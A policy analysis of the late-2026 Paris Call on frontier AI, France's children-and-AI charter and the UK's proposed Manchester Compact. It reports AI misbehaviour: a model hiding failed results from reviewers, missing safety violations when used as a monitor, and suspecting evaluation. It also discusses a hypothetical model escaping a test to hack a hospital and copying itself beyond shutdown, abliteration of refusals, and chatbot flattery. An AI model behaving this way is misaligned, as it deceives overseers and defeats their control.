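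Developers of frontier models make several promises of their own, including an unconditional commitment to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Given the last phrase, a company could arguably keep its word without allowing evaluators any more access in 2027 than it did in 2026. Developers do not promise that testing will happen before release, or that evaluators may publish what they find.

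This is much weaker than the mandatory testing before release that the Norwegian and Finnish appeal had called for. The softer wording may have been necessary to get companies to sign.

The promise about shutdown is firmer because it omits the qualifier "where appropriate". Developers commit to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Including internal use matters because the summer's incidents happened during testing, and a promise limited to the products customers use would not have covered them.

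It still has gaps. "Within their control" leaves out copies on other people's computers. Mistral, for example, publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, so anyone can download and run them. It can switch off its own service but not the downloaded copies. Developers promise to have a mechanism but do not say when they would use it. Their examples include restrictions and pauses as well as shutdowns, so a fairly mild measure might count. An outsider could check the mechanism only by watching the company test it, and no company has promised to allow that.

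The remaining items for developers are softer:

- They acknowledge the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards. They mention abliteration, a technique that finds the internal activity behind a model's refusals and suppresses it, so that the model stops refusing. They want to address this while keeping the benefits of open weights, but do not say how.
- They recognise that a company's internal rules must require continuous risk management, live monitoring for new abilities, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect its researchers.
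- They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. A company could work on this for years without finishing.

Governments commit to less in this part. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but none promises to introduce a bill. Such a law could matter a lot, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a strong reason to prevent it. The stated purposes are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, and these can conflict. For instance, a low cap on damages would give companies certainty at the victims' expense.

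### Alerts and whistleblowers

In the third commitment, all signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They call rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build them on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

The declaration is vaguer about the details. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two groups.

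But they do not define "serious" or "timely", or say whom a company should contact. They agree only that it is worth exploring whether a joint mechanism would help. Macron announced a commitment to better sharing of alerts, which accurately describes the first sentence of this part of the declaration but overstates the rest.

The promise on whistleblowers is clearer. Policy makers commit to offer secure, confidential channels where employees and others can report reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check whether each country has such a channel.

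It may change little, though. EU law already requires France, Finland and the Netherlands to provide confidential channels for reporting breaches of many EU rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could write to an office in Ottawa or The Hague, but that office could do little if the employer fired the engineer for it.

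### If a signatory's model escaped from a test

Suppose one of the American companies is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on its own servers. Overnight the model gets onto the internet and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and the engineers notice in the morning.

By then the company should have a way to stop the model, since the shutdown promise covers internal use. Engineers can use that method if the model is still running on the company's servers. If the model has copied itself to a rented machine, the copy is arguably outside the company's control, and the promise would not cover it, even though this is where a shutdown is most needed.

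The company should also warn others. This is both a serious cyber incident and an AI control incident, and a company that told nobody would struggle to argue that it had kept its commitment to share information. But if it waited six weeks and then told only the US government, it would be difficult to point to a sentence it had broken. The signatories did not list victims among those who should receive information, so the hospital would have to rely on other laws or the company's goodwill.

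Disclosure is the clearest duty here. Developers promise without qualification to disclose known risks, and the model's ability to escape is now one of them. They do not say when they will do so, so the company could perhaps wait until it released the model and disclose the risk in a paragraph of the accompanying documents.

Under the Paris Call, France should share what it learns with other governments and have a confidential channel ready for any employee who believes the company is hiding something. French prosecutors could open a case under ordinary hacking law with or without the Call. Nobody would have to pause training, let in outside investigators or delay the release.

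### Seoul, Hiroshima and the EU's AI Act

The signatories present their work as a continuation of earlier efforts, which were stricter on some points. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier Safety Commitments. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists Zhipu, a Chinese developer. The signatories of the Paris Call include neither Google nor any Chinese company.

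Each company in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish the details before the French summit in early 2025. The Paris Call sets no deadline and no conditions under which a signatory must stop developing or deploying a model. The Seoul promises arguably still stand, but they apply only to the companies that made them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

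The main weakness of the Seoul system is that each company chooses its own threshold. A company nearing its threshold can rewrite its framework, and it will be under the most pressure to do so when it has an impressive new model and a competitor is about to release one.

The Hiroshima process is broader and less strict. In their October 2023 code of conduct, the G7 governments asked developers to test their models, report publicly on the models' capabilities, and share information about incidents. In 2025 the OECD introduced a common questionnaire on how companies follow the code, and it publishes their answers. Readers can therefore compare companies, although nobody audits the answers. The Paris signatories could have adopted something like this as a first step towards their repository.

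The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

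| | Paris Call | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on risk** | None | Each company sets its own | None | No fixed limit, but developers must reduce systemic risks |
| **Outside testing** | Where "appropriate" | External red-teaming as good practice | Encouraged | The Commission can test models |
| **Incident reporting** | General commitment, no deadline | Companies work towards sharing information | Encouraged | Compulsory, "without undue delay" |
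| **Penalty** | None | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the Lyon example, the Act would seem to give the Commission two things the Paris Call does not, a right to a prompt report and a way to punish a company that did not send one. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the company could argue that the law did not cover an unreleased model's escape. The Commission would probably answer that breaking into a real hospital is no longer research. Until a court settles the point, the Act may not cover training and internal use, which the developers promised to cover in the Paris Call.

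### CeSIA's objection

Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI, had criticised the Paris Call as toothless. Stanciuc also pointed out that the signatories had set no shared risk limits.

Shared limits and enforcement are separate problems. A shared limit is a rule that no company may break, such as a ban on releasing any model that can reliably copy itself onto outside machines. Enforcement means that somebody can find out whether a company has broken the rule and penalize it if it has. The Seoul companies had limits of a sort but no enforcement, and the Paris signatories have neither.

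CeSIA had made a similar complaint in February 2026, when delegations from more than 80 countries met at an AI summit in New Delhi and arranged their declaration under seven "chakras", or guiding themes. It titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (seven chakras and zero constraints for AI).

The best evidence for CeSIA's view is the record of earlier promises. CeSIA reported in another newsletter, *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, that Anthropic had broken its flagship commitment not to train or deploy a model until it had shown that its safety measures were sufficient. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on caution, so if it can drop such a promise, the others presumably can too. Barrot noted that the summer's incidents also happened despite such promises.

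The Paris Call included no risk thresholds for AI. In Seoul two and a half years earlier, 27 countries and the EU had agreed to develop such thresholds together in the following months, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. They were considering thresholds such as a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Paris Call also brought governments no closer to agreeing on the international "red lines" that campaigners had asked for by the end of 2026.

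No signatory appears to have answered CeSIA in public, but there is a reasonable case for what they did. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, and the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, would be unlikely to join one soon. The companies could sign a declaration in a day, whatever the US government thought of it. Common tests may also have to come before common limits, because a limit means little if two laboratories measure the same ability and get different results. On this view, the first commitment is a step towards what CeSIA wants.

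Voluntary promises can also turn into law. After Seoul, companies published safety frameworks, and the EU later asked for very similar documents in its code of practice for developers. Even before that happens, employees, journalists and investors can quote a specific public promise when a company fails to keep it.

This case works for shutdown mechanisms, where the developers were definite about what they would build, but poorly for outside testing, because it is hard to accuse a company of breaking a promise to do what is "appropriate". It also assumes that the important developers take part, and Google and Meta did not. They do not seem to object to voluntary promises as such. At the end of September both had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in a self-regulation accord with the Trump administration, as Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord* reported.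 That accord was only "moral", as Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) put it.

CeSIA is right about enforcement. The reply about common tests explains why there are no shared limits yet, but not why the signatories set no date for agreeing on the tests. They could meet part of the objection without a new law by setting a date for the repository and naming an office in each country that must receive a company's alert within a fixed number of days.

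## Did the call prepare Macron's announcements on children and AI the next day?

The call probably did not prepare Macron's announcements on children and AI. France had spent months preparing the report and the charter on children that it published on 10 November 2026, and no published account of the call seems to mention a discussion of children. But Macron presented the two subjects as parts of one plan, and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the children's charter.

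"The next day" is also only partly right. In an interview with the French daily Les Echos on 9 November, the day of the call, Macron called for a ban on AI that endangers children, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*. Euronews and other outlets reported this on the 10th. That day a commission of experts delivered its report to Macron, and in the evening the Élysée published the charter.

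### The experts' report

The nine experts titled their report *Protéger sans empêcher* (protecting without preventing). They were led by the AI researcher Serena Villata and two psychiatrists, Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. They studied the risks to people who use chatbots, AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) and AI toys. They worked for France's council on AI and digital technology, held 55 hearings with doctors, researchers, companies and child protection groups, and made 18 recommendations, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

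Besides children, they considered the vulnerabilities of individuals and of society as a whole, and warned about manipulation before the 2027 elections, as reported in El Plural's *Francia pone el foco en los chatbots que explotan las emociones* (2026). They started from the paradox that 33 million people in France were using generative AI at the beginning of the year, yet many of the French distrust it.

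Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the findings. An AI writes the whole newspaper, so its details need more caution than usual. It reports that one in four people aged 12 to 17 uses generative AI every day, and that nearly half of young people in France discuss personal matters with it. The main providers train their models on such conversations unless the user refuses.

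The experts were also worried about flattery. Researchers found that the eleven models they tested took the user's side far more often than humans did, even when the user had done something harmful. Users who got this approval wanted to come back. A company that made its chatbot more critical might therefore lose customers, and a researcher cited in the report thinks companies have an interest in leaving their models as they are.

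The report's gravest cases are those of two American teenagers, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Their families blame the companies, but no court has ruled on the claims. Character.AI and Google settled the first case in January 2026, but the settlement does not establish that they were responsible. OpenAI disputes the second case and argues that the boy should not have used its service without his parents' consent.

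There is less evidence about AI toys. An organisation that tested some found that they told users where to find knives and talked about sex. The testers were adults looking for faults, so the results show that toys can say these things but not how often a child would hear them.

Two of the recommendations bear most directly on all these products:

- The experts want limits on emotional bonds with AI. Such a limit could, for example, stop a companion app from telling a lonely child that it will be sad if the child logs off.
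- They want multidisciplinary checks before generative AI for non-professional use reaches the market, according to EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026). A psychiatrist might notice a problem that an engineer testing the same chatbot would miss.

The second recommendation would cover products for adults as well as children. In that respect it was broader than Macron's proposal, although the experts were asking for checks rather than a ban like his.

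### What Macron wants to ban

Macron told Les Echos that if there was "a risk for children with certain uses of AI", then "it must be banned". *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) gives the original French of the last part as "alors il faut l'interdire". By "it", he presumably meant the uses he had just mentioned, though the singular could literally mean AI as a whole.

He also said that AI should be banned when it "threatened" children's "mental health or their brain". Euronews' English headline is broader and covers any threat to children. Its French headline, *Macron veut interdire l'IA lorsqu'elle menace la santé mentale des enfants* (2026), limits the ban to mental health, as do those of the German, Italian, Spanish and several other editions. These are closer to what he said but leave out the brain, by which he probably meant effects on learning and development.

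The legal route is unclear because Macron named no bill and listed no products in the published extracts. He said that France would "advance European regulation" and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same. His office said the children's charter was meant to inform national and European debates on legislation. One possible route is the EU Kids Act, a law still in development, which OpenAI mentioned three days later.

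EU law may already prohibit some of what Macron wants to stop. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator would have to prove the distortion and the likely harm for each product. A new law could instead bar children under a certain age from using a whole type of product, as Macron wants to do with certain social networks for under-15s. He has not said whether he would use an age limit for AI too.

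### The case for and against a ban

Nobody prominent seems to have specifically endorsed or opposed the proposed ban in the days after the interview, perhaps because Macron had not said what it would cover. The main groups' positions are still fairly clear from what they said about regulation in general.

Children's organisations had asked for strict rules four months earlier. In a statement that Save the Children published before a UN summit, campaigners called for respect for children's rights to be "a condition of doing business, not an optional extra". That demand would naturally lead to a ban on products that fail the condition, though the campaigners were not responding to Macron's proposal.

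OpenAI takes a softer position in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published on 12 November. It supports legislation with enforceable protections, including safeguards suited to a child's age, tools for parents and regular risk assessments. But the company, which has a commercial interest in keeping young users, also wants to preserve children's access to AI for "learning, creativity and opportunity".

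The experts had a similar worry but not the same interest. Their title suggests they did not want protection to become a general ban. According to Le Courrier de France, they noted benefits for isolated people and for pupils with disabilities. A ban on all chatbots for children would remove these benefits.

The evidence of harm is uneven. The Élysée's summary of the report included a claim that chatbot use reduces cognitive faculties by around 55%. Le Courrier de France traced this to a study of 54 adults in Boston, who wrote essays for 20 minutes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers measured how information moved between brain areas and found a difference of up to 55% between two of the three groups. They did not measure a loss of any faculty or test any children, and they declined to call the effect damage.

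Two other figures have similar problems. The claim that 92% of adolescents spend too much time on these tools comes from a survey of 764 young users. The 92% includes anyone who overuses at least one of four types of tool, and the figure for ChatGPT and similar chatbots is 45%. The claim that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI is based on about eleven of 107 respondents.

None of this makes the products safe. The case for a ban looks strongest for AI companions and toys built to bond with children, because the danger comes from their purpose and children can easily do without them. The case is much weaker for chatbots in general, and the claim about children's brains needs better studies than these.

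### The children's charter

The children's charter came from the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. France had launched the coalition with Spain and Kenya in July, alongside a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva, and not for the November meetings. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 member states and several UN agencies. The launch was probably on 7 July, the date given in UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), although the ministry dated its announcement 10 July.

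The contents list of the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) includes a preamble, a set of common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. It also includes two annexes on how to organise the research and how to evaluate AI and communicate the results. OpenAI sums up the principles as safe AI that suits the user's age. The commitments are voluntary.

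The research programme is the most developed part. Research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results too. Otherwise, a company could fund ten studies and release only the two that make its product look good. OpenAI promised the research network $2 million for tools that measure AI's risks and benefits for children. The network may study OpenAI's own products, so any results that are bad for the company would be an early test of the publication rule.

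Before the signing, French officials also described both independent evaluations of generative AI systems on the market and access to data from the companies' models. A researcher may find a harmful answer by chatting with a product, but needs the company's data to find out how many children have received one.

Macron had promised more than the charter contains. He told Les Echos that companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and pre-certification", with a review of models before they reached children. Certification normally means an assessor can refuse to approve a product. But according to Le Courrier de France, the word "certification" does not appear in the charter, and the companies themselves carry out the tests before release, "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant).

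With pre-certification, someone outside the company would examine a talking teddy bear, or the signatory's model it runs on, before it went on sale, and could keep it out of the shops. Under the charter, the AI company decides whether a test is relevant and does the testing, and independent researchers may examine the model once it is on the market. The toy maker has made no commitment unless it also signed. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports a stricter standard put forward at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November, that children should never encounter untested models.

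The list of signatories is uncertain. OpenAI has confirmed that it signed at the Forum. Macron's office said beforehand that the charter would bring together OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. This is good evidence that Anthropic intended to sign, but not that it did.

The National reported that the United Arab Emirates also joined a French declaration on children, but this may not have been the charter. The Paris Peace Forum launched another text the same day, the *Children First Declaration* (2026), which covers children's rights and welfare in general. It deals with hunger, disease and forced displacement as well as digital harm, so signing it does not show support for the charter.

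### What connects the two days

The best evidence for a connection is Macron's interview with Les Echos, in which he said he wanted a framework for three kinds of danger: "our children, democratic security, and major national security issues". He also said France was creating "the beginnings of frontier AI regulation". So on the day of the call he was already treating protecting children and controlling frontier models as parts of the same project.

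OpenAI also links the two events, because it signed the Paris Call and the children's charter within about a day of each other. If Anthropic signed the charter as planned, two of the leading frontier developers made both sets of promises. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that the head of Mistral was on the call, but it is unclear whether Mistral signed the charter.

Both texts also rely on independent evaluation and voluntary promises. They share a weakness, because the companies test only "where relevant" in the charter and support outside evaluators only "where appropriate" in the Paris Call. But a common framework for testing whether a model can break into a hospital's computers would be of little help in finding out whether a chatbot makes a 13-year-old dependent. The hacking test has a fairly clear result, while assessing dependence may take months of observation, much of it by psychologists.

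The Paris Peace Forum connects the call to the charter less closely than Stanciuc's account suggests. Stanciuc wrote that the Forum opened on the day of the call, but the Forum gives its dates as 10 and 11 November. The charter was part of the Forum's programme, while the call took place at the Élysée the day before the Forum opened.

Against a connection, there is the history of France's work on children. The Forum had launched an earlier coalition on children and AI at Macron's summit in February 2025, together with the organisation everyone.ai, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). In common principles issued by the G7 (2026) under the French presidency, digital ministers promised to work for a safer online space for minors. Both subjects had been on France's diplomatic agenda for more than a year by the time of the call:

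| Date | Children and AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris Peace Forum launches its coalition | Macron hosts the AI Action Summit |
| June 2026 | G7 ministers' principles on minors online | AI executives' lunch at Evian |
| July 2026 | Coalition behind the charter launched in Geneva | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | | Norwegian and Finnish appeal; Security Council meeting |
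| 9 November 2026 | Macron proposes a ban in Les Echos | Leaders' call and Paris Call |
| 10 November 2026 | Experts' report and children's charter | |

The experts' work was also well under way before the call, and nothing said on the call could have changed their findings. They held 55 hearings, which would take eleven weeks at one per working day, and then had to agree on 18 recommendations. The Élysée says the report extends a reflection on digital technology and democracy that Macron began more than a year ago. It posted its page on the report at seven in the morning on 10 November, about ten and a half hours after it posted the Paris Call.

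The list of participants also suggests that Macron did not intend to use the call to gather support for the charter. Spain and Kenya would have been obvious guests for that purpose, since they had launched the coalition with France, but neither is among the eight countries that dpa named. Of those eight, only Canada, Japan and the Netherlands were members of the coalition in July.

The accounts of the discussion do not mention children either. Macron wrote on X about risks to "notre sécurité collective" (our collective security), and none of his three priorities concerned children. Children are also absent from the British readout and the reports of Takaichi's remarks. The Paris Call, as published on Government.nl, aims to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions". One of the fifty participants may still have raised the subject without anyone reporting it.

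The call is very unlikely to have prepared the substance of the announcements. The experts had already finished their work, and a charter with two annexes on research methods was almost certainly nearly final before the leaders spoke.

Diplomatic preparation is harder to rule out. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on the call the day before the signing, and Macron or his staff could have used it to settle a last objection to the charter. But by early on 10 November French media already expected both companies to commit to it, and companies' lawyers rarely approve such a text overnight. Any private conversation about the charter probably confirmed an agreement officials had already reached.

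Even so, the timing was probably deliberate. Macron's staff controlled the date of the call and the delivery of the report, and knew when the Forum would take place. Putting everything into two days let him appear as the leader dealing with AI's dangers to national security on Monday and to children on Tuesday, with an interview that covered both.

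## What has followed from the call?

Most of the visible follow-up has come from the UK. On 30 November, three weeks after the call, Burnham named the agreement he wants from the G20, set out four guardrails for it and promised details of new standards by mid-December. It is unclear whether the signatories of the Paris Call have started their joint work.

The call probably did not prompt the British plans that followed it. Stanciuc had reported in September that Burnham wanted a global deal through the G20, and Burnham's office did not mention Macron or the Paris Call when it announced the details. A cyberattack on a British ministry and a letter from the AI Security Institute seem to have mattered more.

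### Burnham's statement to MPs

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, MPs who chair other parliamentary committees and regularly question the prime minister. The week before, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times.

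His larger worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. He thought the world was close to a tipping point, after which people might not understand the improvements or be sure they could control the result. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

The agreement would be called the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 leaders. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives them short names:

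- Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI for good: the public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

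Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It will cover AI's opportunities as well as its safety. He sent the MPs a separate two-page letter that evening, which the government published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had briefed Burnham on the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute published at his request. Burnham read the MPs their main conclusion, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling them if development continues as it is. The directors said they believed this but remained highly uncertain.

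According to Faisal, they wrote that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

The letter also covers how much of AI researchers' work AI already does. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

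These figures make the timetable for the Manchester Compact look slow. Anthropic's share rose that far in six months, and the Manchester summit is almost a year away. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then, but he has not said what governments should agree on sooner.

The institute had also evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. This rose to 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). In 85% of runs it suspected someone was examining it.

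That last figure is awkward for Macron and Burnham, who both rely on independent evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators could have all the access they wanted and still pass a model they should have failed. The missed violations are a separate problem, because developers hope to use models to check other models' work.

### What became more specific after 9 November

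Burnham's pledge on standards changed the most. In the readout of the call, the UK committed only to "look to advance work" on them. Three weeks later, the pledge was that the AI Security Institute would publish details "for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. Because the details are for discussion, the institute could meet the deadline with a fairly preliminary paper.

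Burnham's G20 pledge also became firmer. On the call, he had promised only to put AI at the top of the agenda. He now wants a named agreement with four parts, which the other members would have to accept. This makes the pledge more useful but much harder to keep.

The offer of the institute's expertise changed least. Burnham had already made it to the others on the call, and on 30 November he extended it to "other countries" in general. He also offered to help AI companies with independent evaluation of their models. He still did not name any country that had accepted or say how many staff would be involved. The government's latest budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the institute's share is unclear.

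### The guardrails and the Paris Call

Two of Macron's three priorities, independent evaluation and faster alerts, have close equivalents among the guardrails. No guardrail deals specifically with the third, more responsibility for developers.

| Guardrail | Closest part of the Paris Call | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Developers promise mechanisms to shut models down | Burnham also wants models that do what people want in the first place |
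| Transparency | Signatories promise to share alerts, and developers to disclose known risks | Burnham specifies that both governments and the public should know |
| Independent verification | Developers support outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Burnham leaves out the qualifier but gives no detail on access or timing |
| AI for good | Signatories aim for "safe adoption" | Burnham makes public benefit a guardrail, while Macron did not make it a priority |
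| None | Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | Burnham's four guardrails do not cover liability |

The control guardrail is the most ambitious of the four, and by the institute's account nobody can fully meet it today. If no known method makes a model consistently do what its developers intend, a strict version would rule out every current frontier model, which Burnham surely doesn't mean. A workable version might limit how often a model may depart from its instructions in an agreed test, and specify what its developer must do if it exceeds that limit. The Paris Call's promise is more modest but achievable now, because a company can build an off switch for a model it doesn't fully understand.

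On transparency, neither text sets a deadline for reporting incidents. The UK is about to set a domestic one through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mainly covers organisations that attackers target, so a hospital would have to report a break-in, but the developer of the model that caused it might not. Government departments are not yet covered, though ministers promised to review this after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

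Ten companies signed the Paris Call, whereas the Manchester Compact would be an agreement between governments. G20 agreements are not binding, but governments can pass laws to carry them out. Such laws could apply to Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, none of which signed in Paris. Burnham has also approached developers directly. On 28 November he asked Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman within days.

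### American reservations

Trump restated his position to foreign leaders on 19 November, ten days after the call and before Burnham's statement. He said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent's presence on the call had evidently not signalled a change of policy.

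The United States also holds the G20 presidency until the UK takes over. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the US would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Days later, on 2 September, the G20's innovation ministers gave it most of what it wanted by agreeing on a non-binding text, the Carolina Principles, which favours existing regulators over new ones. The leaders are expected to adopt the text in Miami, at the meeting for which the institute is preparing its standards.

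The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that Britain was among the countries that agreed. So Burnham's government had accepted the American approach about three weeks before he asked the UN for global rules.

The two positions are compatible, but only just. None of the guardrails requires a new regulator, and existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute could do the checking. The ministers' statement also covered standards, which Burnham could build on. A new international institution like the one Norway and Finland proposed would be much harder to reconcile with what the G20 agreed in September.

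TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that major differences on oversight and safety remained. The September agreement shows the United States and China can accept the same text on AI when it requires little of either. Burnham needs them to accept a text that requires more, including outside checks on their leading companies.

### Chinese ambitions

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in China. The United States was not among them. The Chinese government may prefer to develop standards through this organization, where it has more influence than in a G20 process run from London.

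This does not rule out Chinese support for the Manchester Compact, since a country can take part in both. But independent verification could be a particular obstacle, because Chinese officials may not want experts chosen by Western governments to examine their country's most advanced models, and American officials may object to experts chosen by China examining theirs. Each country could instead test its own developers' models by a common method and share the results, though each would then have to trust the other countries' testers.

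Politico describes the British plan as an attempt to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions, according to a Greek summary, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain's first task, by this account, is to get consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. This suggests that the government has settled, at least at first, on the less demanding meaning of "standards".

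Politico presents Gordon Brown as a model for Burnham. Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, convened governments for the financial reforms that Burnham had cited at the UN. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the plan, because banks were already failing when Brown's G20 met, and governments were paying to rescue them. Burnham is asking an American president who opposes strong rules to act mostly against harm that has not yet happened.

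The Greek headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which would be the obvious fallback if the G20 could not agree. Burnham could recruit the countries that backed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal or the Paris Call. But neither the United States nor China signed either text, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries to take part to secure global guardrails against loss of control.

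### Disagreements in London

The British government has also been divided. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The new Cabinet committee may help, because Burnham can use it to settle such arguments himself.

He came to the subject fairly late. According to Enikos, he admitted that he had needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet. He also told MPs it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since he took office in July, and some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months.

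The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although it faces pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A reasonable argument for this order is that most frontier developers are based abroad, and a British law that differed from other countries' laws might lead them to delay releases in the UK.

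The drawback is that Trump, or any other G20 leader who delays the agreement, could also delay British legislation. Meanwhile, the institute would still rely on companies' cooperation for much of its access. Burnham could avoid this by preparing a bill now and adjusting it to whatever the G20 agrees. He would also have more to offer in negotiations if Britain already required the checks he wants other countries to accept.

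### The Paris Call since 9 November

It is unclear whether anyone has joined the Paris Call since launch day, although the Canadian government described it as open to new endorsements. It is also unclear whether the signatories have formed a working group, agreed on a timetable or begun a first joint evaluation. They set no deadlines, so a month without progress would not break their commitments.

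The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), published on 2 December, is a separate call about European leadership and competitiveness.

The governments could move first on secure channels for whistleblowers, because each can set one up without the others. The common framework for evaluation will probably take longest, since competing companies must agree on the tests.

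The AI Security Institute's work for Miami could shorten that. If the institute publishes usable methods for testing whether a model can hack or evade control, the signatories could adopt them without waiting for the G20. Developers would then face one set of tests instead of two. Burnham's office did not suggest this on 30 November, but the UK would not have to sign the Paris Call for it to happen.
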